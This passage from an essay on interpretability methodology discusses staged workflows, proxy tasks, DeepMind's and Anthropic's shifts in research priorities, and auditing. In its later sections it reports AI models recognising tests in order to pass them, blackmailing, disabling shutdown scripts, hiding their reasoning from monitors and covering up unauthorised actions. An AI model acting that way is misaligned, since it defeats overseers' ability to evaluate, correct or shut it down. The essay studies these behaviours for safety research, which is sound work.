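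Some of the plans would need changing. In another example, the GP learns that the model took a patient's hair colour into account and asks for this to stop. The system turns the request into a question for a decoder ("Is hair color influencing this decision?") and adjusts the model's weights until the decoder answers "No". It then asks the decoder the same question about other patients to check that the correction worked. But the adjustment might have changed only the activations that the decoder reads, and the model might still use hair colour in some other way. A safer check is to change the hair colour in a patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes. The agenda's verification stage includes tests of the model's behaviour, and these should carry more weight than the decoder's answer.

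Barez also argues that if an edit fixes the problem, the system must have located the right components. But Hase and colleagues found that edits to GPT-J worked about equally well whether or not tracing had located the fact in the edited layer.

Experts can be wrong too, and the system would make their mistakes permanent. One of the agenda's examples is a patient with a cough and breathlessness after a long flight, for whom the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation points to jet lag as the more probable diagnosis, and the system offers to steer the model towards it. But jet lag doesn't cause breathlessness, which after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung. A correction like this should need more than one doctor's approval.

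### Concepts without a word

Barez's fourth step assumes that someone can match each important component to a medical term. A suitable term may not exist if the model has learned something that people haven't.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that people may not know in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. They searched its activations for directions that separate the line of play it preferred from weaker lines it had considered. To filter out meaningless directions, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate each concept, and kept the concept only if that version then played better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also removed concepts that were already well represented in human games.

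The researchers then taught the remaining concepts to four leading grandmasters, without needing to name the concepts. The players first tried to solve some positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices in similar ones, and finally tried positions they had not seen. All four improved, but the sample is small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or to this sort of puzzle. Still, solving new positions is a better test of understanding than saying that an explanation makes sense. But this test requires skilled students and a clear way to tell good answers from bad ones, which many other fields lack.

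In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest inventing new words. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector for that word. People can then use the word in ordinary requests. In their demonstrations, one new word controls the length of the model's answers and another makes the answers more varied.

Both of these words stand for ideas that people already had, so the demonstrations show that people can teach a model a word. Teaching people a word for one of the model's own concepts is harder. They would need to learn from examples when the word applies, as the grandmasters did, and researchers would still have to check by intervention that the concept has the effects people expect. As with any label, two people can also use a new word confidently and mean different things. The same kind of test would help researchers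 detect this, by giving both people new cases and checking whether they apply the word in the same way as each other and as the model.

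## Should interpretability research follow fixed stages?

A researcher who states requirements, locates components, intervenes on them and then tests whether people understand the result does far more work than one who labels a feature and stops. Is the extra work worthwhile, and do researchers have to do it in that order? The case for fixed stages has three premises:

1. Researchers easily mistake hypotheses about a network for findings.
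2. Separate stages expose the mistake, because each one requires a different kind of evidence.
3. If everyone uses the same stages, readers can compare studies.

The conclusion is that researchers should work through a common set of stages in order.

### How far the premises hold

Plenty of evidence shows that researchers mistake hypotheses for findings. Joshi and colleagues found in their audit that readers could take the wording of about half the claims as stronger than the evidence. They compare the problem to topic modelling, in which a program sorts words into clusters and people readily find meaning in arbitrary ones.

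Separate stages do expose some of these mistakes. Probes found phrase boundaries in BERT, for example, but Elazar and colleagues showed by intervention that removing this information hardly affected the model's predictions. The intervention would have given the same result at any point in the project, though. Munigety patched GPT-2 before extracting any features, and this improved the project. The order matters mainly because researchers should write down a prediction before they see the result. An extra stage helps only if a wrong explanation can fail it. The coset account of the permutation networks passed three interventions, but networks without usable cosets passed them too.

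Following the same stages is not enough to make studies comparable. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders looked at seven studies that tested circuits by intervention, and no two had made the same methodological choices. Knowing that all seven had completed a "causal verification" stage would not help a reader compare their scores. Benchmarks such as *MIB* make results more comparable because they also fix the prompts, the replacement activations and the metric.

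So the premises support the weaker conclusion that anyone who publishes a claim about a mechanism should show which tests it passed and what choices went into those tests, but the research doesn't have to follow a fixed order.

### Objections to starting from a requirement

Most workflows begin with a task or concept that a person has named, but the network may not divide things up the same way. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look, weigh and feel the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, someone who tests a network only for carried digits won't discover that it adds with Fourier transforms. Starting from components helps a little, but every method of examining them also misses some things.

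A project doesn't have to end with the concept it started with. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a project in which Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up. They came across features that seemed to be active only on people and things the model had learned facts about, and others that seemed to be active only on those it hadn't. Steering these features could make the model give a made-up answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" in response to a simple question. Obeso and Ferrando had not planned to look for this concept, but that did not make steering a weaker test of it.

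Researchers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to study, which Sharkey and colleagues call streetlight interpretability. Much of the evidence about workflows comes from GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind's team doesn't recommend exploring such small models, because their quirks may not carry over to current ones. Small models are still good for finding faults in methods. If a method yields thousands of explanations of a small network that computes XOR, we need a reason to trust it on a larger one. Success on a small model is much weaker evidence about a method than failure is. The usual stages can't reveal that a task was badly chosen, because they begin after that choice.

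Sometimes researchers have to explore before they can state a requirement. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, prefers to start with an interesting question and try many things until the answer becomes clear. One project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a definite goal, the researchers found a direction that seemed to represent this character. Only then could they ask a precise question, such as whether keeping the direction at a high value makes the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. They might never have found the direction if they had insisted on a measurable task from the start.

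A workflow can allow for this by having researchers explore first, then state what an explanation must do, and then test it. The test needs new prompts, because the prompts that suggested the explanation are likely to fit it. Lindsey's team also had unusual advantages, including early access to new models, where there is more to discover.

### Objections to what the stages produce

Mistakes in an early stage can carry into later ones. Suppose a model uses ten components for a task, and localisation produces twenty candidates, of which eight are real. Perfect causal verification will eliminate the twelve false candidates, but it will never examine the two components that localisation missed, so the final explanation will omit them. Later stages are therefore much better at catching false candidates than omissions. Attribution patching can cause such omissions, for instance when a component's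 gradient is zero.

The remedy is to return to an earlier stage. A completeness test can sometimes show when this is necessary, but it can miss components that depend on the ones already found. Google DeepMind's team doubts that complete reverse engineering is within reach, partly because of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for an ablated one.

A result can also pass every test and still be useless. Even a perfect account of how GPT-2 compares years would leave most people's questions about current models unanswered. Such worries have led the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic to change what they work on.

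### The pragmatic position

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse engineer models completely. It gave up this goal partly because its own and other people's progress had been disappointing, and partly because newer models behave in ways that matter more for safety. The team now starts from a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

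The North Star usually concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, so the researchers also choose a proxy task that they can measure on current ones. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had made progress on the North Star. They then try the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develop a new method only when these have failed.

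The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite all the research that had gone into them.

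The 8 per cent may not reflect what the model would do if it thought the situation was real. The direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could cause the bad behaviour directly. Google DeepMind's team raises this possibility but doesn't believe it. However, several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the result depends on which direction researchers use. Researchers could check whether the direction has other effects by subtracting it in situations that the model already believes are real. If the model behaves worse there too, subtracting the direction changes more than its awareness of tests.

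The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also supports using proxy tasks. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were better at revealing things nobody was looking for, like the features Obeso and Ferrando found.

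Sometimes researchers can explain a model's behaviour without studying its internals. One team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resist after this clarification, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

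A proxy task can also test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. This resembles an auditor's job more closely than most interpretability experiments do, although some obviously suspicious documents in the training data made the goal easier to find. Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention can also be a sufficient test. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests.

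The team also allows projects that begin with curiosity, but recommends setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that confirms the finding. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, for instance, compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. The base model could continue reasonably well from "Wait", so perhaps it was already able to reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

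A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research may produce more breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. The team's impression is that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, but it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

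### Whether success on a proxy carries over

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task means little unless there is a reason to expect it to generalise. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". If every lie in the proxy task comes with an admission, this detector will get the same perfect score as one that responds to something more fundamental about lying, but only the second will work on a model that lies more carefully. Joshi and colleagues think a good score justifies a broader conclusion only if the evidence rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the real goal.

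Both groups recognise the danger but recommend different precautions. Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could differ from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the proxy when it no longer tracks the goal well. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumption that would make success on the proxy carry over to the goal, so that they know what to check and what will go wrong if the assumption is false.

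The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how this could help. Google DeepMind's team wonders whether the model is detecting tests or just fictional scenarios. If every test in the data is also fictional, no analysis of that data can separate the two. Researchers would need cases with one but not the other, such as a realistic task in an obvious test and a story with no test in it.

The two groups also draw different lessons from the classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind's team saw the failure as a reason to spend less time on sparse autoencoders. Joshi and colleagues think it was predictable, because the training data did not determine which features should generalise, and see it as a reason to evaluate and constrain the method better.

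More recent work gives some support to Joshi and colleagues. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and lower accuracy on questions about that knowledge is an obvious proxy for success. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

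Joshi and colleagues don't require a unique explanation for every purpose. Detecting a concept requires knowing the activations only up to a rotation, stretch or shift, since a linear classifier can adapt to any of these. Steering requires finding the subspace that contains the concept, and editing a piece of knowledge requires separating its individual variables. Someone who only wants a monitor can therefore manage with a very incomplete explanation, which is close to the pragmatic view. Stating an assumption doesn't guarantee that it will hold in the next model, so researchers would still have to test each new model.

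### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also does basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

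One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This increases the need for methods that inspect activations directly.

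Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the situation influenced its decision. Lindsey's team has recently invested heavily in such investigations.

Starting with simple methods is still sensible, but which simple methods work may change from one generation of models to the next. Reading the model's written reasoning was enough to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour, but it will explain less if newer models leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

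Some researchers still hope to understand whole networks. Cammarata, at Goodfire, thinks the prospects are much better than the field had assumed, because researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits directly and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. In this view, much of the disappointment came from using a second network to extract lists of hypothesised features. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, also study individual neurons, but judge them partly by how useful they are in practical tasks. Using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. If results like these hold up, research on neurons and circuits could meet the pragmatic standard while still aiming for a complete explanation.

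### What happens to the four stages

The pragmatic approach keeps the requirement stage, but the goal must lie outside interpretability, such as stopping the model from behaving differently in tests rather than reconstructing its activations accurately. Researchers state this goal first in projects that begin with a proxy task. In exploratory projects, they state it after they have found something interesting.

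Localisation becomes optional. The Gemini investigation skipped it completely, and the work on Sonnet 4.5 needed a direction that changed the model's behaviour but not an explanation of how the model computes it. Skipping localisation saves a lot of effort if the only goal is to change behaviour. It is riskier if a developer wants to be sure that a capability is gone, because other pathways may still produce it.

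All these examples still use causal tests, but they often test something different. For example, adding a sentence to Gemini's instructions intervenes on the prompt, and it supports an explanation of the behaviour without identifying any component of the model.

Translation also remains, in a different form. Google DeepMind's team wants the final evidence to make sense outside interpretability. It prefers evidence that steering with a certain vector increases blackmail to a claim that a feature is "causally meaningful" and has a plausible label. Lindsey also mentions a growing need to explain the causes of misalignment to the public.

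### Making studies auditable

Lan and colleagues care more about whether other people can check a result than about how researchers work. They point to the dispute about permutation networks, where readers needed a third study to reconcile two peer-reviewed ones. A hospital or bank deciding whether to rely on such research can't wait for a third study each time.

They propose a public platform for reviews that continue after publication. It would collect replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results, which people now share in forum posts and private messages, where others can't easily find them. For example, a forum commenter used causal scrubbing to retest Wang and colleagues' circuit for the task with Mary and John. The commenter recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference and wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. The platform would link such a result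 to the claim it concerns, and someone else could try to resolve the uncertainty.

Researchers would then turn checks that had proved useful into guidelines. Lan and colleagues give some simple examples:

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The explanation works only on the original data | Test it on counterfactual inputs and data from elsewhere |
| The authors chose favourable examples | Use random samples or all the data, and report failures |
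| The method finds structure in anything | Run it on a random baseline |
| A probe shows only a correlation | Follow it with an intervention |
| The choice of corrupted prompt affects the result | Use several sets of prompts |
| A feature misses some cases of its concept | Measure how many it misses, and investigate them by intervention |

The last part of the proposal is a system that records what each claim depends on. Suppose a paper relies on an earlier finding that a certain head in Pythia attends to the previous token. If someone shows that it usually doesn't, as Haklay and colleagues did, the system would mark the paper's claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. AI agents could help trace these connections and rerun code, with people checking their work.

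Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct, because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements, stay open to revision, and be one consideration among many. They also think nobody should rely on the guidelines until people have tested and improved them in practice.

The permutation dispute shows why this warning matters. Stander and colleagues' study would probably have passed most of the checks in the table, but its weakness became clear only when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried the same interventions on other networks. A general checklist is unlikely to include an experiment like that, but a reviewer who knew the subject might suggest it. Continuous review therefore seems more valuable than the guidelines, at least for disputes like this one.

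Lan and colleagues argue that an explanation needs an audit even if it works in practice, because someone still has to define "works". If a steering method does well on a benchmark, for example, they would want to know whether the benchmark represented how people later used the model. They answer the objection that standards will discourage unusual research by saying that researchers should remove any guideline that has no good justification. They draw on a standard in biology for the minimum that a report on a microarray experiment must contain, and on a framework in medicine for rating how certain evidence is. Both concern the evidence that scientists present, so a similar standard would leave interpretability researchers free to explore in any order.

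The platform needs many active users and so far has none. Checking other people's work takes time and brings little recognition, so Lan and colleagues suggest public profiles that give reviewers credit for replications and corrections. They have not tested whether this would attract enough people. They also have no solution for the largest models, where exhaustive checks would take too much computing power.
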